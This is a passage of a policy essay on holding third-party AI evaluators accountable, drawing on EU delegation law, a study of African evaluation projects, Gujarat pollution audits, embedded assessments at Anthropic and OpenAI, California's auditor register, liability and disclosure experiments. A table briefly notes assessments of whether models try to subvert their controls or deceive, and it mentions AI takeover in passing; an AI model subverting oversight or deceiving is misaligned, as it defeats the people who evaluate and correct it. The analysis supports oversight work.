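The EU's rule on delegation comes from a 1958 case about scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to even out the price of scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an EU institution can delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use courts must be able to review against objective criteria. It cannot delegate wide discretion, because the delegate would then be making policy in the institution's place.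 An institution also cannot free a delegate from duties that bind the institution, such as giving reasons for decisions.

The court has since applied the doctrine more flexibly. In 2014, it let the EU's financial markets agency restrict certain trades in an emergency, because the legislation set detailed conditions and courts could review the agency's decisions. But that agency is a public body, and the court might be less willing to allow a private assessor similar powers.

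If the Commission let an evaluation firm make binding decisions about whether a developer's tests reflect "the state of the art" under Article 55, it would probably be delegating the kind of discretion *Meroni* forbids, because the phrase is so open-ended. The Commission would delegate no power if the firm only reported its opinion and the Commission made the decision.

An assessor's opinion can fall outside the American doctrine for the same reason. In Illinois, an auditor's finding of substantial compliance is formally only advice, because it binds neither the Attorney General nor a judge. But the Attorney General's office may have no one who can repeat the tests, so it may drop any case in which the auditor was satisfied. *Consumers' Research* suggests that federal courts would not object even if an agency approved a private recommendation every time. The law is therefore least likely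 to limit an assessor's power when officials defer to the assessor out of habit.

The position changes if a statute attaches consequences to the assessor's opinion. The original SB 813 would have done this through its presumption of reasonable care, so a private body's decision would have changed an injured person's chances in court. A law that banned the release of uncertified models would go further. An assessor has given advice if the developer can carry on after a refusal unless an official steps in. If the refusal alone forces the developer to stop, the assessor has exercised public power, and the legislature should have set limits on that power and provided a way to appeal.

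### Who has the means to evaluate

People can have a formal say in an evaluation without being able to carry one out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) presents a framework for studying this, called PAAI for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. Access refers to the terms on which evaluators get those resources. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is good enough for its purpose, and independence is whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish and continue without anyone's approval.

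The researchers searched more than 200 sources and found 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that met their criteria. Three of the researchers each coded every project independently, using public documents, and then settled their disagreements. The projects fell into three groups.

| Group | Projects | Who held authority | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | 4 | Outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design | None or minimal where assessed |
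| Dependent innovation | 5 | Africans led the design but did not control the resources to run tests | Partial, or limited to written critique |
| Constrained independence | 3 | Africans led the design and controlled at least some resources | High in two, partial in one |

Money was only part of the problem. A study of ultrasound scans used images from hospitals in five African countries, but researchers in Barcelona designed the evaluation and did the analysis. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of computing power did not keep the African hospitals from running it. Two other projects were highly independent with modest resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time, and a South African team relied on volunteers, its university's hardware and some rented computing.

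Adan and colleagues then checked whether the same pattern appeared among richer countries. They coded the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any test. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's staff wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. Kenya's staff had also worked on Kiswahili, which was one of the three languages, along with Telugu and Hindi, where automated scoring was least reliable. An institute that could run and score its own tests would have been better placed to catch such errors.

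The study's main finding is that design authority alone never gave evaluators more than partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which weakens it as evidence. They define partial independence as controlling the design while relying on resources that someone else can withdraw. The documents also cannot show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models, or whether they ran them without anyone recording it. The study does show that a country can contribute tasks, translations and named authors to an international evaluation while others control how it runs.

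Hadfield and Clark suggest that a poorer country could rely on the oversight that richer ones pay for. This would save money, but the country would also adopt other people's choices about which harms to test and how to score them. A Kenyan regulator worried about fraud in Kiswahili might get a thorough report that doesn't cover it.

The researchers have not yet applied PAAI to private evaluators in rich countries, but its questions fit them. METR's independence in assessing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would probably also count as partial under the study's definitions, because METR chose its own tests but OpenAI controlled its access to the model.

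Rules meant to protect assessors' independence could also reduce the number who qualify. Adan and colleagues were able to check eight projects with an African evaluator against AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum standard, and none documented all of its conditions. They note that few academic evaluations anywhere would, and that organisations which already had the necessary resources did most of the drafting. If a legislature made AEF-1 a condition of a licence, it might exclude many of the people who now have the least say.

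The researchers propose that each participant in a joint test lead the work on at least one category of harm, including how to score it. Each should also have its own access to the models, under written terms that last several years, and be free to publish separately and keep using the tools it helped build. A government that licenses assessors could adopt these conditions and require developers to give several evaluators direct access, including at least one from outside the small group that already has it.

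## Holding assessors to account

An assessor with a good claim to decide what a rule requires can still do the job badly. Suppose the model in the invented hacking test solved 23 of the 100 tasks, but the firm wanted to keep its client, so it recorded five of the successes as failures and reported 18. Or suppose the model solved 18 and the firm reported that honestly, but it had picked its 20% threshold without much thought for the companies a ransomware gang would attack. Those companies are hardly better protected in the second case than in the first.

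Most controls on assessors come from financial auditing, where scandals have usually involved fraud or auditors who were too close to their clients. These controls might well catch the altered results, but it is much less clear that they would catch the careless threshold.

### Who chooses the assessor and who pays

In most schemes, the developer chooses and pays its assessor. An Illinois developer will pick its own auditor, although the state's Act bars auditors from holding a financial interest in the developer or taking a fee that depends on the result. An auditor on a flat fee still has a reason to please the developer, because it wants to be hired again the next year.

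Under licensing, developers still choose their assessor, but from a shorter list. Connecticut's pilot lets a state department approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The federal FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. An IVO known for strict verdicts could still lose work to others on the list.

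Letting developers choose their assessors can weaken the criteria even if every assessor is honest. Suppose ten firms sincerely disagree about how many attempts a hacking test needs. If developers keep hiring the ones that think a single attempt is enough, the stricter firms will shrink or close, and lenient interpretations will become normal. Taking the choice away from developers would address this problem, which rules against shareholdings and bonuses do not.

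### The Gujarat pollution audits

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to hold auditors to account in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute have needed an annual audit since 1996. The private auditors in the study visited each factory three times a year, measured its emissions and reported to both the factory and the state regulator.

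The scheme had strict formal rules. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. The going price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were presumably making numbers up.

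The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two heavily polluted regions. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly selected half of the factories in each region for a new system that ran for two years. These factories had to use an auditor assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee that covered proper measurements and a modest profit. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated, but not which ones would be. In the second year, their pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the repeat readings.

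Late in the second year, the same agencies repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. Of the auditors' readings there, 29% falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and many of these were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the effect held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. So the new rules changed how auditors behaved, rather than simply bringing in more honest ones.

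A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution had also fallen at the factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, mostly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once, so their experiment cannot show how much each change mattered. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

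### Which features would carry over to AI

Central payment would carry over to AI most easily. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". A regulator could fill this gap by charging large developers a levy and paying assessors from it, much as Illinois already charges developers for the cost of running its scheme. Gujarat's flat fee also covered the true cost of the work. This matters for AI because a cheap model test will probably be weak.

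Random assignment is harder in frontier AI, which has a handful of developers and not many more qualified assessors, who specialise in different dangers. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and a large supply of auditors who could all take the same readings. A regulator could still choose at random among the firms competent in each area and keep the chosen firm in place for three years, so that it had time to learn how the developer works. This would stop developers from always getting the most lenient interpretation, though it would not make any firm's interpretation better.

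Repeat checks would work well against fraud. Suppose a second assessor examines the saved records of 20 of the 100 hacking tasks, chosen at random. If the firm had recorded five successes as failures, the second assessor would have about a 68% chance of drawing at least one of them. If the firm did the same in three audits, its chance of going undetected every time would be about 3%.

But the checker would not catch the careless threshold. In Gujarat, the state had already set the pollution limits, so the agency only had to repeat a measurement. A checker who repeated the honest version of the hacking test would confirm that the model solved 18 tasks, compare 18% with the same 20% threshold and agree that the model passed. To test the first assessor's interpretation, a second assessor would have to choose its own tasks, number of attempts and threshold before seeing the first assessor's choices.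 That could cost as much as the original assessment, so a regulator might do it for only a few models a year.

Accuracy payments could do harm if a regulator copied them without official criteria. An assessor paid for agreeing with a second assessor would earn the most by using whatever threshold it expected the second to use. Both would settle on the most common figure, and an unofficial 20% threshold would become the rule in practice even faster.

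The Gujarat auditors also sent their reports to a regulator that punished polluters. If an assessor's report goes only to the developer, the developer has less reason to change, even if the report is honest.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside the company it assesses, under terms the two negotiate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who work inside banks. When Anthropic gave METR employee-like access the following month, it also said that evaluators need expertise in how evaluations can go wrong and should not own shares in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

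OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The terms differ by assessor and by AI company. The table uses METR's first high-access assessment at Anthropic, as described by METR and in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

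| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Staff and time | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
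| Access | Internal data, about fifteen staff interviews | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; researchers who can give context | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning; selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
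| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three assessors can tell the public when redactions affected their conclusions. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. That right is valuable, but Anthropic still controls much of what readers can check. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's November assessment to keep confidential information from helping competitors. This may be true of every line it removed, but only Anthropic and METR can verify it.

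OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

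The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying of these terms, because a company's most powerful model may be one it has not released. If Transluce finds a problem in such a model, the public will not learn of it from the report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the complete findings and can question managers. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

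A company can also control a report by delaying it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, and its November terms let it request delays. A delay is reasonable if a report would show criminals how to get around a safeguard, and security researchers often give software makers 90 days for the same reason. But models are improving so fast that, after 90 days, a finding may describe a model the company has already replaced. METR published its Anthropic assessment on November 5, a week after its staff finished the work.

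The selection of assessors is a bigger problem here than payment. Neither METR nor Transluce took a fee for these assessments, although Anthropic gave METR free computing and OpenAI is paying for Transluce's. OpenAI also reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate reasons, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether it had ever rejected someone for being too critical.

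*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a clear no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside, and disclosing the ties does not remove them. Gyges also argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

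Gyges's objection is stronger on authority than on independence. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, so Amodei's comparison leaves out the main source of a supervisor's power. The point about independence is overstated, because METR showed some independence when it disputed Anthropic's view of its early warning threshold in November. But nobody knows what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop a release. Developers could answer part of the objection by giving assessors fixed terms and promising to publish the reasons for ending a term early.

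### Who inspects the assessor's work

After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a permanent nonprofit body that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The board decides who may audit these companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. Congress let companies keep choosing their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the requirement was not adopted.

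An inspector of AI assessors could read a sample of their files in the same way. The inspector would catch altered results and missing records, and could catch some poor interpretations by asking why the firm chose 20%, whether it considered other figures and whether it used the same one for every client, because a firm that hadn't thought much about its choice would have little evidence to support it.

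The inspector would struggle to fault a firm that had argued carefully for a lenient threshold. A financial inspector can compare an audit with detailed auditing standards, and New York's Comptroller could check the bias audits against the city's formula. Cotra finds that AI lacks settled methods, so an inspector who disliked an assessor's approach could often say only that it would have chosen another. Publishing that opinion would still be useful, because later assessors would have to respond to it.

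No official inspects AI assessors like this yet. Illinois has given nobody the job, and California will mostly rely on complaints.

### California's register of AI auditors

AB 1405, as enacted, requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system to comply with state law. A firm that only measures what a model can do might therefore not have to register.

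To register, a firm gives its name, its certifications, the laws it audits under and a description of its services of up to 500 words. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement, and the Act does not tell the agency to test any firm's competence. The most useful item is the firm's standard operating procedure, which must name the standards the firm applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. Firms can redact trade secrets, so a reader may learn which standards a firm uses but not its thresholds.

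The independence rules bar an auditor from having a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, although reasonable pay for the audit is allowed. An auditor also may not audit its own work, or assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

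The rule on auditors taking jobs with the developer is weaker. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The enacted text only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they take part in the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as their work on it ends.

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. It can remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. This is fair to the auditor, but it is hard to see how a firm would fix a biased audit that a developer had relied on for a year.

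The bigger weakness is that few people will have anything to report. The auditor must give its report to the developer, but the Act does not require anyone to send it to the agency or publish it. A developer will rarely complain that its audit was too lenient. That leaves the auditor's own staff. The Act forbids a firm to stop its employees from reporting violations to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or to punish them for doing so.

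Licensed accountants must register too, but they count as meeting the Act's rules on independence and the contents of reports if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing broke the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. This spares accountants from having to follow two sets of rules, but a board whose experience is in accountancy may have to judge a dispute about testing AI. The Act is also unclear on whether the agency could remove an accountant from the register by itself.

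A firm that carelessly chose a 20% threshold would probably break none of these rules. The Act requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only to the extent that appropriate ones are available, and none sets a threshold for hacking tests. Auditors must exercise independent judgement and assign people with the necessary skills, but a firm can do both and still choose a bad threshold. They must also describe the audit's limitations, such as gaps in the evidence, but a debatable threshold does not clearly count as a limitation.

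The Act lets the agency use regulation to adopt further professional standards on competence and conduct. The agency could use that power to make auditors state and justify each threshold they choose, and it would not have to decide itself which threshold was right.

### Who can sue the assessor

A developer could sue an assessor under their contract for a careless assessment, but it has no reason to if the verdict was favourable. People harmed by the model do have a reason to sue, but they have no contract with the assessor.

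After a scandal over breast implants, European patients tested in court whether a certifier owes anything to the people who use a manufacturer's products. The French manufacturer PIP had filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of medical gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body and had approved its quality system. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010 and PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women who had received the implants sued TÜV.

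One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The EU directive in force at the time required notified bodies to carry out "appropriate inspections", a vague term that TÜV had interpreted for itself.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice largely accepted TÜV's interpretation. It held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

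National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in another case in 2020 it held that a negligent notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In 2021, an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV had been negligent. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation settled the question about surprise visits for the future by requiring notified bodies to carry out one at least every five years.

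The certifier owed patients a duty because EU law, in order to protect them, made the certificate a condition of selling the implants. A law that banned the release of uncertified AI models would put assessors in much the same position. An Illinois auditor's position is less similar, because a developer can release a model whatever the auditor reports, and only the Attorney General can sue over violations of the Act. A hospital that lost its files when a model hacked it would have to persuade a court that the auditor owed it a duty under ordinary negligence law.

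American courts have differed on whether people who rely on an assessor's work can sue the assessor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court allowed a lender who had relied on an audit to sue the accountants for fraud but not for negligence, because the number of possible negligence claimants had no limit. Courts have been more generous to people with physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in her new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

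Under the *Ultramares* approach, the victims of a hacking model could sue the firm that altered five results, but not the one that chose a careless threshold. Even a court that allowed negligence claims would usually compare an assessor with its competent peers, so a firm that used the same 20% threshold as everyone else would probably win. The Schmitt case shows that a lawsuit can bring a certifier's interpretation before a judge, although the ruling came more than eight years after the operation.

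Heavier liability could also drive away the assessors most needed in AI. A large accounting firm can insure itself and defend a lawsuit for years, while a single judgment could close a small nonprofit. Legislators could reduce this risk by capping liability for honest mistakes and leaving it unlimited for fraud, but victims would again have little protection against a poor interpretation.

### Mandatory insurance

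AI Frontiers' essay argues that IVOs have the wrong incentives, and proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An IVO keeps its fee even if it approves a dangerous developer, whereas an insurer that makes the same mistake has to pay the claims from its own capital. The essay treats California's SB 813 as a failed bill. The state has since enacted a version without the liability shield that the essay describes, but the essay's argument still applies because developers there can choose their own IVOs.

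Unlike the other controls, insurance creates a financial reason to look for better criteria, even if no official could tell the insurer which ones were better. An insurer that honestly applied a 20% threshold would still lose money if the right figure was 5%. It could also charge a developer more for a lax test without having to prove that the law required a strict one.

The incentive is weakest for catastrophes, because insurers limit how much they will pay. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million a year, so its financial stake is a hundredth of society's. A shared fund would help. American nuclear plant operators must buy private cover and also contribute to an industry pool if an accident costs more than that cover pays. But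 even a large pool would be too small to cover the worst outcomes that AI laws are meant to prevent, and no insurer could pay claims after an AI takeover.

Insurers also learn from claims. They have years of data on burglaries and hacked companies, but none on catastrophes caused by AI. At first they would have to rely on the same model tests as everyone else, and they would probably hire METR or a rival to run them. Insurance, like the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose, would work best for frequent, visible harms such as fraud or stolen data.

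How strict insurers are also depends on the courts. An insurer pays only if its customer is liable, and victims may be unable to prove that a particular model caused their loss or that the developer was careless. If judges accept industry practice as reasonable care, an insurer could safely accept it too, even if that practice is weak.

Developers would still choose and pay their insurers. By the essay's reasoning, an insurer that lowers its standards to win business would suffer for it later. That holds for losses that arrive within a few years, but an insurer covering a rare catastrophe could collect premiums for a decade before anyone learned that its price had been too low. The managers who set the price might have left by then.

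Insurers would also have little reason to let outsiders examine their criteria. An insurer that knew which tests predict real losses could price its policies more accurately than its competitors, and it would lose that advantage by publishing the tests.

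## Whether publishing the criteria is enough

An insurer with good tests would have a reason to hide them, but legislators can require assessors to publish their tests. Publication costs less than the other controls because it needs no inspectors, random assignment or lawsuits. It would also reveal the careless 20% threshold, which checks for fraud would not. But someone still has to notice that the threshold is careless and be able to change it.

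### What a useful disclosure contains

Suppose the invented firm reports that it tested the model's hacking ability "using recognised methods" and found no unacceptable risk. Nobody could show this was wrong, because the firm has not said which methods it used or what risk it would consider unacceptable. The table compares entries like this with ones a reader could check.

| Item | Too vague to check | Specific enough to dispute |
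|---|---|---|
| Reading of the open term | "We considered catastrophic cyber risk" | A model "could pose a catastrophic risk" if it can spread ransomware between companies without help |
| Source of the reading | "The statute and best practice" | The firm's own judgement, because no official has defined the phrase |
| Rejected alternatives | None | Thresholds of 5% and 50%, with the reasons for rejecting each |
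| Tests | "Realistic exercises" | 100 simulated networks without security staff, each about eight hours' work for a skilled person |
| Threshold | "Acceptable performance" | An observed score below 20%, fixed before testing began |
| Elicitation | "Reasonable effort" | Safeguards off, one attempt per task, with the tools and computing budget listed |
| Materiality | "No material exceptions" | Two more solved tasks would have changed the verdict |
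| Effect of other defensible choices | None | The model passes at 30% and fails at 10%; it also fails at 20% under the strict rule for chance error |

The entry on how other choices would have changed the result helps readers most, but assessors are also most likely to leave it out. A hospital manager who knows no statistics can see from that entry that the model passed narrowly and that another competent firm might have failed it.

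The firm can do some of these checks in minutes, such as recalculating its verdict at 10% and 30%. But repeating every task ten times takes roughly ten times the computing, so a small firm may have to admit that it doesn't know whether more attempts would change the result.

An assessor could abuse this entry by reporting only alternatives that leave its verdict unchanged. It should therefore list the alternatives before it sees any scores, and include the one its harshest critic would choose.

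Compliance auditors can make the same kind of disclosure. An auditor reporting on whether a developer "substantially complied" could state which breaches would have ruled out a favourable verdict and whether a stricter reading of the phrase would have changed the result.

### What Illinois, California and the EU make public

None of the main laws requires all of this, although the Illinois audit makes a large difference to what the public can read.

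| Rules | What the public gets | Who makes the redactions | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | The developer's summary of the audit findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report | The developer | Redacted passages and the auditor's working papers |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's framework and its summaries of risk assessments and outsiders' involvement | The developer | Outside assessors' own reports |
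| California's register of AI auditors | Each auditor's standards and procedures | The auditor | The audit reports |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the developer's framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The developer | The detailed reports that the AI Office receives |

The Illinois General Assembly required the auditor's report to include the audit's methodology, a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, a list of the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have. The lead auditor must sign the report. But an auditor could meet the methodology requirement by stating that it interviewed 12 people and read 300 documents, without explaining how it interpreted "substantially complied".

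The developer then has 30 days to publish its summary and the redacted report. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify its redactions, but only as far as those concerns allow. The auditor's trade secrets are not on the list, so a developer would struggle to redact a threshold just because the audit firm considers its method proprietary.

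Illinois officials may see no more than the public does. The developer sends the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General, and if they ask for access to the report, the Act lets the developer redact that too. A later section exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, but the Act gives officials no clear right to demand one. The Attorney General could probably get a copy during a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, which the redactions might hide.

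The evidence behind the report is even harder to obtain. A developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions protect valuable secrets, but they might leave the auditor with very few records that a second auditor could use to check its reasoning.

Under the EU code, the AI Office can learn far more than the public, so an official could correct a bad threshold that no outsider saw. This helps only if the Office has enough staff to read what it receives. Illinois relies more on outsiders but lets the developer decide what they see.

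The Illinois rules would be better if the auditor added a sentence to the public copy saying whether the redactions would change a reader's view of the verdict. Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI can already do this. An official with access to the full text could settle disputes over particular passages.

### The case for publication

Publishing criteria lets critics challenge them. Holznagel could question Facebook's 72-hour limit because it was in the audit report. New York employers that declared themselves exempt gave no reasons for critics to examine. Publication also helps regulators who did not write the criteria. If ten assessors publish ten different limits on the number of attempts, an official can see that the law needs a rule and can start from those ten.

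Publishing the criteria can also help before anyone reads the report. An assessor who expects criticism may choose a threshold more carefully, and can tell a client that a lenient one would look bad when published. Research on health and safety disclosures gives this some support. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) reviewed that research in *The Limits of Transparency* and noted that when disclosure helps, the benefit usually comes more from changes in the behaviour of those who must disclose than from what recipients do with the information.

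The best argument for publishing AI test criteria is that disclosure can improve the behaviour of those who disclose, so a disclosure rule can succeed even if almost nobody reads the disclosures. But experiments on conflicts of interest have found that disclosure can also make their behaviour worse.

### Experiments on advisers with conflicts of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people protect themselves when they learn that an adviser has a reason to mislead them. They randomly assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or guessers. The guessers estimated the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, while the advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30.

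Some advisers earned more when the guesser was accurate, and the others earned more when the guesser guessed too high. In one group of these conflicted advisers, a bold, underlined note on the advice sheet told the guesser how the adviser earned money, while in another group the guesser got no warning. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports that the jars' actual value averaged $18.16.

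| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no warning | Adviser gains from high guesses, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

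The warning made the advice worse, raising suggestions by $4, while guessers widened the gap between the suggestion and their own estimate by less than $2.50. Guessers' errors grew and advisers earned more. The average guess after a warning was almost exactly right because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars, but individual guesses were further off than without one. The fall in guessers' earnings narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, so the evidence for larger errors is stronger.

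Guessing the value of coins in a jar is an unusual task, and the guessers had little information of their own. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) used a more realistic task. In the version described in Cain's dissertation, 261 people took part, and the guessers estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. They had photographs, maps and details of each house, and kept the same adviser throughout. The advisers also knew the prices of comparable homes. The four houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of about $236,000 when the guesser did not know about the conflict, and $255,000 when the advisers had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Guessers discounted the disclosed advice this time, but not by enough, and according to Loewenstein and colleagues they again earned less than guessers who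 received no warning.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, although some toned their advice down instead. They may also feel that it is fair to mislead someone who has been warned. In a follow-up study, people judged biased advice less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict.

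Another experiment, by Cain and Moore, may matter more for published thresholds. They asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students the number was random, and others that it came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. A reader who sees a 20% threshold labelled "our own judgement" may similarly start from 20% when deciding on the right figure.

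### How far the experiments apply to AI assessors

The results apply most directly to the conflicts of interest that an Illinois auditor must list in its report. If the report discloses that the lead auditor hopes to work for the developer, readers know to be cautious but not how far to adjust the verdict. The disclosure could also make the auditor feel less obliged to be strict.

The coin-jar findings apply less well to published criteria. The guessers learned that the adviser had a motive to mislead them, but not how the adviser had reached a figure. Full disclosure of test criteria shows how the assessor reached its verdict, so a regulator who distrusts the assessor can recalculate it. This is closer to letting the guesser open the jar and count the coins. An assessor might still feel that publishing a lenient threshold entitles it to use one, but nobody has tested that.

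Assessors also have reputations to protect, unlike anonymous students playing for a few dollars. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations at stake. They suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This offers little reassurance about AI assessments, because the assessor's client is the developer, not the people who need protection from a lenient assessor. A reputation for leniency might therefore win the assessor more work.

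Other experiments have produced results more favourable to disclosure, which seems to work better if recipients can punish biased advisers or get many rounds of feedback. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An assessor who allows one attempt where a stricter firm would allow fifty has not lied, and may sincerely believe that one is enough. Feedback will not help much either, because readers may wait decades for a catastrophe to show which verdicts were wrong.

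### What investors do with published audit thresholds

Financial audits are a closer comparison, because their readers are professionals and the figure auditors publish is their own judgement. Since 2013, Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has required auditors of many listed companies to describe, in addition to their verdict, the main risks they found, the scope of their work and their materiality threshold, which is the size of error they treat as important. The Netherlands also made auditors disclose the threshold, while American and international standard-setters decided against requiring it.

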